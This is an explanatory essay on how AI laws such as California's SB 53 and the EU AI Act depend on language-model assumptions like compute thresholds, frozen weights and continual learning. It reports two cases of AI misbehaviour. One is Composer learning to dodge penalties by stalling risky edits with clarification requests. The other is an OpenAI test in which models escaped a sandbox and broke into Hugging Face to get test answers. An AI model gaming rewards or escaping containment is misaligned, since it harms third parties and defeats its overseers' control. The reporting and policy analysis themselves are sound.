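# How AI rules depend on today's language models, and what a change of technology would do to them

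## What current AI rules assume about the technology

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a question, a document or a page of code, calculates which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and other agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer to execute.

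When legislators began to regulate the most capable AI systems, those systems were language models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, in its chapter on general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 of 2025 both single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. AI companies have also published safety frameworks, policies in which they state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Both the laws and the company policies are based on how developers made and sold language models in the first half of the 2020s. Some of those practices follow from the technology, but others are little more than business habit, and some have already begun to change.

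### From training run to released model

A model's responses depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers or more that the program multiplies and adds to get from the input to the next fragment of text. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of an existing passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes the usual sequence as pretraining on text from across the internet, sometimes an intermediate stage, and then post-training, in which the developer uses rewards and examples to bring out desirable behaviour, such as following instructions or declining dangerous requests.

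Engineers count this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This total is called training compute, and stricter duties start at 10^25 FLOP in the European rules and 10^26 in the Californian ones. Running the finished model is called inference. It takes only about two FLOP per weight per fragment, but every request requires new computation, and a model that reasons at length before answering can use a great deal of inference compute.

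At the end of training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a fixed copy of the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, summarizes the process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Testers at the company, and sometimes at a government institute, test the checkpoint with standard sets of questions and with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The company writes up the results in a model card or system card, then loads the same checkpoint onto its servers. Users reach it through a website or an app. Other companies' software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets the software send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the servers.

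Freezing a model's weights protects the model as well as simplifying the tests. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that when a user praises an answer in a chat, the weights don't change. Given the limits of current models, this is a good thing, because if every reaction changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model racism, and well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training. Developers instead collect feedback, use it to train a new version, and test that version before it replaces the old one.

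*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (May 2026), describes the standard picture of a released model as invariance over time and across users. The same input gives the same spread of possible outputs, whoever sends it and whenever they send it. A test result from before release therefore holds for every user afterwards, to the extent that the test was sound.

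### Four assumptions and four changes

Rules for these models build on four assumptions, and for each there is a technical change that would weaken it.

| Assumption | Rules that lean on it | Change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training is expensive and concentrated in a few companies | Compute thresholds, export controls on chips | Cheaper training |
| The released model does not change | Tests and documents before release | Learning after release |
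| Users reach the model through its maker's servers | Customer checks, monitoring, blocking of accounts | Local operation |
| The model's ability lies in its weights | Protection of weights against theft, legal definitions of a "model" | Ability that lies outside the weights |

Because training is expensive, regulators have only a few companies to watch and can identify them by how much compute they use. A compute threshold, the legal line above which duties apply, is useful only while high training compute and high ability go together. Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken that link, because developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or start from weights that someone else has published. Cursor, which makes a code editor, avoided the pretraining for its model Composer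 2.5 by building it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The cost of matching last year's best model falls fastest. The very best models remain expensive, because the leading companies can spend their savings on still larger runs.

Many checks besides safety reports assume that a released model does not change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on models that keep learning after release, lists benchmark results, a red-team review, tests of the software that depends on the model and, increasingly, an outside body's approval. All of these refer to one exact set of numbers in the released file. If those numbers change, the results and approvals describe a different model, so the paper identifies lost certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning after release. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar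 Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that if each user's copy develops with use, laws that regulate model by model will have to deal with at least as many models as there are users. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates each minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually.

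Of the four assumptions, service through company servers is the most a matter of habit, since nothing in the technology requires it. It lets the maker see what users ask for, refuse some requests, and close an account or withdraw a model. But a model with nine billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, where its maker can neither monitor it nor switch it off. The largest models need far more hardware. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether personal, self-adapting copies will run on company servers or on users' own machines. On company servers, the people who understand the model best would still control it, while on users' machines control would pass to the users, most of whom know much less about testing it.

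*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly clean measurement of where a model's ability lies. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software library, managing files through a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting faulty queries to one database. They scored its first 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from them. With no record of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. When the researchers gave it transcripts and outcomes of its earlier attempts at the start of each new task, success rose to 49.4% under the best of four methods for choosing transcripts, with its weights unchanged. When they also updated the weights through reinforcement learning, success reached 51.6%.

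Testing the weights alone would have missed a gain of about twenty percentage points. However, the experiment's design favours memory because tasks within a setting had much in common, and a stronger model that already solves most such tasks would have less to gain. With the transcripts, the model looked things up less often and finished sooner, but it frequently failed to inspect the task at hand or check its own work. Reinforcement learning restored some of this inspection and checking.

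### Frozen systems and three levels of continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after release, and the term covers very different mechanisms. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish frozen systems from three levels of learning. They model a system's answer to an input *x* as a draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is everything the system carries over from its past, including earlier messages, stored notes and its weights. In a frozen system, *z* never changes. The three levels differ in which part of *z* changes and how long the change lasts.

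Oxford AIGI's post describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that can illustrate all of them. Suppose a programmer tells CodeBot that the team has banned a software library because of a security flaw.

If CodeBot is frozen in the strict sense, it handles each request separately. The correction doesn't affect the next request, and CodeBot may well propose the banned library again.

With in-context learning, the correction stays in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. CodeBot avoids the library for the rest of the session. The next morning, the programmer opens a new session and has to explain the ban again.

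With storage-based learning, CodeBot writes the ban into a file outside the model, and the surrounding software loads that note into the context window in later sessions. The model's weights haven't changed since testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues include in this category chatbot memory features, written "skills" that agents can consult, document retrieval systems, and agents that rewrite their own instructions.

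With parameter-based learning, the correction, probably along with thousands of others, changes the model's weights, so CodeBot no longer needs a note. It may also have learned something broader than the programmer meant, such as a tendency to avoid any library from the same source. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include systems that rebuild their own architecture in this group.

Real products mix the levels. Storage and weight changes can also work separately for each customer, so that the team's CodeBot drifts away from everyone else's, or centrally for all customers, so that a single team's correction reaches every user. Pacchiardi and colleagues are concerned with continuous, automatic adaptation, so they leave out a user's deliberate fine-tuning (a further round of training on chosen examples) and a provider's release of a new version, both of which somebody decides to do.

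Oxford AIGI defines "continual learning" more narrowly, as changes to the weights, because of a safety concern. An operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning in context probably recombines abilities the model already has, whereas changes to the weights might form new ones. Both points are good reasons to treat weight changes as more serious, but weaker reasons for a rule to ignore other kinds of learning. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, stored experience brought most of the improvement, and a regulator concerned with what a system can do six months after its test would want to know about that improvement whether or not the weights changed.

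### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

Learning within a session and learning through stored memory were already ordinary features of commercial products. Chan calls these methods, along with plain retraining, "hacks", and considers them incomplete. Most take a single step without building on what came before, and their storage is crude compared with a brain's memory. Even so, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 newsletter issue, counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on a loop in which a deployed system records its experience, turns it into a lasting improvement and checks that nothing else has broken. Early markets include customer support, law, finance and hospital operations, where companies are tired of repeatedly correcting the same mistakes and of paying for a model to reread the same documents at the start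 of each session.

Models whose weights change through use remained the exception. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself in everyday use. A month later, Oxford AIGI judged that such learning was still fairly distant for the leading models. Later in 2026, Gradient Flow described routine weight updates as the slower half of the field.

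The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old knowledge when it learns something new. Chan considers this less serious than it was, because large models have more capacity and developers can mix old training data with the new or confine the learning to an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the frozen originals. Mirtaheri and colleagues used an adapter. This complicates the idea of a fixed model, and may become a problem for lawyers, because the original file stays the same for every customer while each customer's system behaves differently.

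Companies are reluctant to let a product alter its own weights because they don't yet trust the process, according to the newsletter Gradient Flow. They first want assurance that nobody can poison the feedback, that private data will not leak into the model, and that they can audit and reverse each change. According to the newsletter, companies will probably adopt the practice first where volumes are high and success is easy to recognise.

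Coding fits that description, and the nearest thing to parameter-based learning in a widely used product comes from Cursor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept or reject. In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, over billions of fragments of text. Cursor converts the responses into rewards and uses these to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the adjusted model through its test suites and releases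 it if nothing has become significantly worse.

In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. As a side effect, Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

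Whether Composer counts as a continually learning system is debatable. Its weights change in response to use several times a day, without any customer asking for it. But each checkpoint is frozen while people work with it, every customer gets the same one, and Cursor tests it before release. One could equally call this the usual cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying, run faster than any legislator had in mind. If Cursor kept up its fastest pace, an outside institute that took three weeks to evaluate a checkpoint would finish about a hundred releases later.

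Continual learning has advanced further in narrower systems and drawn less attention there. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature from MVTec, a maker of image-recognition software for factories, that lets an inspection system adapt as production changes. Such a product falls far below any compute threshold, and the worries about general-purpose models hardly apply to it.

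### New architectures or better language models

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that weighs each part of its input against the others. Opinions differ on whether this design will carry AI much further. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three researchers discussed what could still make progress stall by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra said a stall would require both that models stay good only at what people put into their training and that continual learning prove impossibly hard. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces abilities that carry over to new tasks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, agreed about the scenario and added that weak judgment might keep holding models back through more rounds of improvement than people expect.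 Charlie O'Neill of Baseten framed the question as how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner a chip could run.

The heads of large laboratories mostly sound confident. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. That forecast does not depend on any one architecture. In April Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and he now expects difficulties but no insurmountable obstacle.

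Others have left the large companies or universities to build something else. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, considers language models a dead end, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes LeCun's new company AMI, which works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave. Zuzanna Stamirowska's company Pathway is after models that learn from experience and reason in internal numerical states instead of written words, the subject of an interview by Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*

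Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. They explain their reasoning in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any system that acts in it or any simulation of it, so whatever a system knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting for as long as it runs. On this view, a model that stops learning after training is a mistake in principle. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and draws 20 watts.

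A machine like that would upset nearly every assumption in the table, but so far it is only an ambition. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, also rejects the language-model route and relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. By June it had chosen Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). Its systems may learn in a way that no existing test was designed for, but a regulator that looks for large purchases of computing power would easily find the company.

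## California's compute threshold and the models below it

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's main AI safety law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that legislators meant to mark the frontier of the technology. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

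### What counts towards 10^26

The statute uses three definitions to set its scope, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, produces a general range of outputs and can be adapted to many different tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company stops pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model. The definition does not list inference compute, although models can now gain ability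 by reasoning for longer.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A company therefore qualifies as soon as it starts a run that it plans to take past the threshold. A company that adds a little training to somebody else's very large model probably does not qualify, because it must use the compute itself. The list also does not mention the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation.

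The third definition, "large frontier developer", covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments, and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of using their models internally.

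According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors narrowed it in response to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold above the original $100 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. As a result, changing the compute threshold now requires a new statute. In the law's opening findings, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require further legislation.

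### The European and New York lines

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American bills often take their high compute thresholds from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower.

| Law | Compute line | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, for the stricter duties on models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission can also designate models below the line |
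| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million; for a model distilled from a frontier model, above $5 million |

Training a model takes about six FLOP per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights reaches the European threshold after about 17 trillion fragments and the Californian one after about 167 trillion.

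New York's legislature had tried to deal with distillation directly, through a bill that also covered the cheaper "student" model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

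### The argument of 2024

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes the fullest case for using compute as a regulatory measure. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run, and an outsider with access to the records can check it. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a special exemption. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Tests of the model itself should then decide what its developer has to do.

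Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, replied the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to base rules on. Small models kept outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, more careful post-training and distillation all improved models with little extra training compute. If governments had to use compute, Hooker argued, they should adjust the threshold as the field changed and combine it with other measures.

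The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both treat compute as a proxy for something else. They disagree about how often a filter may let a dangerous model through. Heim and Koessler could accept some misses because other rules could catch the models that the filter missed. The European Commission, for example, can designate models below 10^25. SB 53 has no equivalent, so it provides no other way to catch a model that the filter misses.

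SB 53 mainly produces information. Ziosi and colleagues explain it as a response to a dilemma, in which the state may entrench bad rules if it acts early but may be too late if it waits. The law therefore makes companies disclose what they know and lets public bodies check it, an approach that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. But the state collects this evidence only about models above the compute threshold. If developers can build equally capable models below it, legislators will get the evidence for lowering the threshold late or not at all.

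Before the law passed, the legal research institute LawAI commented on a draft of the state's report. Its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), supported thresholds but cautioned that efficiency gains and distillation could make a number based on training compute obsolete. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, seemed to exceed 10^26, though it expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. This supports Hooker only in part, because weak defences don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe, but it does show that a state relying on compute alone would have had no formal reason to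 examine these models.

Developers also disagree on how to count training compute, because a project includes failed runs, small experiments, and text that one model generates for another to learn from. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the question of which activities to include as unresolved. It found only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies.

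### How quickly efficiency erodes the line

Suppose that a certain ability takes *C* FLOP to train today, and that better methods divide this requirement by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*g*^*t*. The time until a tenth of the compute is enough, for instance 10^25 FLOP where 10^26 used to be necessary, is therefore

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*.

The result depends heavily on *g*. Estimates of it range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The last column of the table applies each rate to the 14 months between the signing of SB 53 and early December 2026.

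| Yearly gain *g* | Years until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 | FLOP needed in December 2026 for an ability that took 10^26 when SB 53 became law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 8 × 10^23 |

At the low rate, California's threshold is out of date by a factor of nearly four, which a legislature could accept. At the high rate, both it and the European threshold were obsolete before the California law's first full year was over.

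The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The low figure fits a 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. This method captures improvements in pretraining but leaves out most of what post-training adds, such as the ability to work through a mathematical problem or use a tool.

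The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 work on "catch-up" progress, the rate at which later developers match an earlier model's benchmark scores with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they know that the goal is attainable, can train on better data, and can learn from the earlier model's outputs. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a small model trained for that kind of question. Some methods save a lot of compute on large training runs but hardly any on small ones, so using one yearly factor for all sizes is a simplification.

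The rate a regulator should use depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to catch any model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the catch-up rate is the relevant one, because the danger is the same whether the developer had an original idea or copied a rival. The slower rate better reflects how the leaders turn additional compute into abilities that no model has had before. But I would not base a statute on the figure of 60, because it depends heavily on a handful of benchmarks.

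Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government can recall a product or close a data centre, but once a method for training models with less compute is public, every developer can use it. Barnett's plan, an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, therefore also limits research into such methods. SB 53 requires only disclosure and does not limit research, so its compute threshold can keep covering models of the same capability only if legislators keep revising it.

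### Most Claude models and the figure of 10^27

McCandlish's statement is what we would expect if efficiency had grown quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and because McCandlish said "most," the largest could still be above the threshold. One model above it would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer.

SB 53's main duties apply to each frontier model separately, so one model above the compute threshold would not bring a developer's other models under them. A company with one model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and four at 8 × 10^25 has to publish a transparency report only for the first. The statute encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models below the threshold but does not require it. Companies may well publish the same documents for every model, out of habit or for their customers' sake, but for most of the Claude models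 of 2026 this would be voluntary under California law.

The disclosure also weakens the 2024 argument that compute is easy to verify. It is easy for someone who can see a company's records, but the public had only analysts' estimates until a co-founder chose to speak about it.

By then, people in Washington were already discussing a lower threshold. Anthropic proposed 10^25 FLOP for federal safety legislation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for such a law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the threshold was about a hundred times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it would burden smaller firms and independent developers with rules meant for far more advanced systems. He argued that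 this would give well-funded laboratories an edge because they can absorb the cost more easily.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement. If both were describing the same models, one of them would be wrong by a factor of at least ten. But Sacks may have meant the largest runs anywhere in the industry, while McCandlish spoke of most models from one company. They may also have counted compute differently, since the total for a whole development programme, including experiments and discarded runs, can far exceed the total for the final model.

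The larger the gap, the further behind the frontier a 10^25 model would be. If a leading model used 10^27, it would take 4.2 years at *g* = 3, or about 13 months at *g* = 60, before a hundredth of the compute could match it. If it used 10^26, a tenth of the compute could match it after 2.1 years at *g* = 3, or less than seven months at *g* = 60. Sacks's description of less capable systems is fair if leading models are very large and efficiency grows slowly. With McCandlish's figure and fast progress, a 10^25 line would cover models as capable as those the best laboratories were selling half a year earlier.

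A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second needs about seven million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the final training run costs about $14 million, excluding salaries and experiments. A well-funded start-up could pay that, though hobbyists and most university groups could not, and the cost falls as hardware gets cheaper or faster. Sacks's worry about fixed costs is therefore reasonable, but a revenue test like California's could address much of it by applying the expensive duties only to companies that can afford them.

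### Why the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. According to LawAI, the researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and data, to get the answers to the test, although nobody had expressly told them to.

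OpenAI made the incident public itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says two models were involved, whereas KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three. The accounts agree that California's law did not require a report, and AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* adds that the laws of Illinois and New York would not have required one either. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state also thought the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

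"Threshold" here is easily mistaken for the compute line. The definition of harm is enough to explain the outcome, whatever compute the models had used. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
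- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in to steal test answers injured no one and caused nowhere near a billion dollars in damage, so it does not meet the first three. The fourth is a closer call because the models did get around their developer's controls. The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" may not apply, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not escape. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception *against the developer*, and someone would also have to show that the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side, but the state evidently did not read the clause broadly enough to cover the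 episode.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have changed none of this. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked for a different change to the law in August. Constantin reports that it wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to watch for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The law would then apply to another incident like the Hugging Face one even if it caused no death or billion-dollar loss, but only if the model involved counted as a frontier model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's stricter earlier bill, SB 1047.

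California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices.

### California's two reviews

Two days after the lawsuit, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out recommendations including baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If "all" is meant literally, the compute threshold would no longer decide which companies have duties, though it could still decide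 which have heavier ones. The standards would also cover many companies that pose no catastrophic risk, which the legislature narrowed SB 53 to avoid.

A separate review covers the compute threshold itself. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether and how the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and McCandlish's disclosure.

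The department must prefer definitions that a company can apply before it begins training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify, which favours a measure like compute. Tests of a model's abilities do badly on the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists. Revenue does well on all three but reveals little about the technology. The department must also take account of federal thresholds and align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of the Californian law allow, so if Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, California would probably adopt it too.

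A harder problem is that no single compute threshold can track both the frontier and a fixed level of danger for long. Under the statute, the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the threshold has to rise if the leading developers train ever larger models. But the catastrophic risks that the law describes don't depend on how large the leading models are. A threshold tied to a fixed level of danger has to fall as training a model of given capability takes less compute. With *g* = 3 it would have to fall tenfold about every two years, and with *g* = 60 by a factor of 60 between one annual report and the next.

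### A model that crosses the line while in use

So far, the models measured against California's compute threshold have finished training before release. Continual learning creates a different problem, because a model's total training compute keeps growing while customers use it.

Take a model with 10^11 weights that has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP when it goes on sale, half the Californian limit. It then learns from 10^13 fragments of text a month through changes to its weights. At six FLOP per weight per fragment, this adds

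6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month.

At 6 × 10^24 operations a month, the company uses up the remaining 5 × 10^25 in about 8.3 months. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model becomes a frontier model early in its ninth month on the market. The company releases no new product that day, and the model can do almost exactly what it could do the day before.

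The company might have had duties from the start, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who *intends* to use more than 10^26 operations. The definition arguably applied if the company had planned a year of such learning. But if the company said it was deciding month by month whether to continue, a regulator would have trouble proving that it intended to pass the threshold.

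The date when the model crosses the threshold also depends on which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, a model first produces answers, which takes about two FLOP per weight per fragment, and then learns from them, which takes six. If both steps count, the monthly total rises to 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the model crosses after a little over six months. But if customers requested and paid for the answers, producing them is ordinary inference, which the law doesn't count.

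Cursor's five-hour training cycle for Composer draws on billions of fragments. If each cycle used five billion and cycles ran around the clock, the total would be about 7 × 10^11 fragments a month, far below ten trillion. At that rate, the model in the example would need more than nine years to reach the threshold. Central learning from users will push a model over 10^26 only if it happens on a much larger scale, or if the model was already close to the threshold when it went on sale.

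Now suppose a million customers each have a copy that learns separately, and the same 10^13 fragments a month are divided among them. Each copy learns from ten million fragments a month, which takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP. The company's monthly total is still 6 × 10^24, but a single copy would need about 700,000 years to use up the remaining allowance. If the law treats each copy as a separate model, in practice none would cross the threshold. A regulator could instead treat the copies as versions of one model and add up their training. Together they would then cross the threshold in the ninth month, even though each copy had learned from only a millionth of the fragments.

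Stored memory brought most of the improvement in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, but it does not count toward California's compute threshold because it adds no training compute.

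## What reasoning models did to the rules

The European AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model whose scores rose when it spent more computation on each answer, without any further training. Legislators had just finished writing rules around the old method, so we can check how well those rules worked when the method changed.

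### How computation per answer becomes ability

An ordinary language model starts writing its answer straight away, and an early mistake in a proof usually spoils the rest. A reasoning model first writes out its working at length, often hidden from the user. It splits the problem into parts, tries an approach, finds errors and starts again. At two FLOP per weight per fragment, a model with 100 billion weights uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 fragments and a hundred times as much to write 100,000.

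Developers can also run the model on the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or one that passes a check. This works best when answers are easy to check, as with computer programs that can be run against tests.

Longer thinking did little for earlier models. According to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning changed that by teaching models to use the extra thinking. OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed that the model's score on a hard mathematics exam rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) notes that on some tests, a model without reasoning would have needed ten times the training compute to perform as well.

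### More computation on users' questions

In February 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, set out what inference scaling might do to AI governance in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). He revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). In both versions, the effect depends on whether developers use the extra inference compute to answer users' questions or to train the next model.

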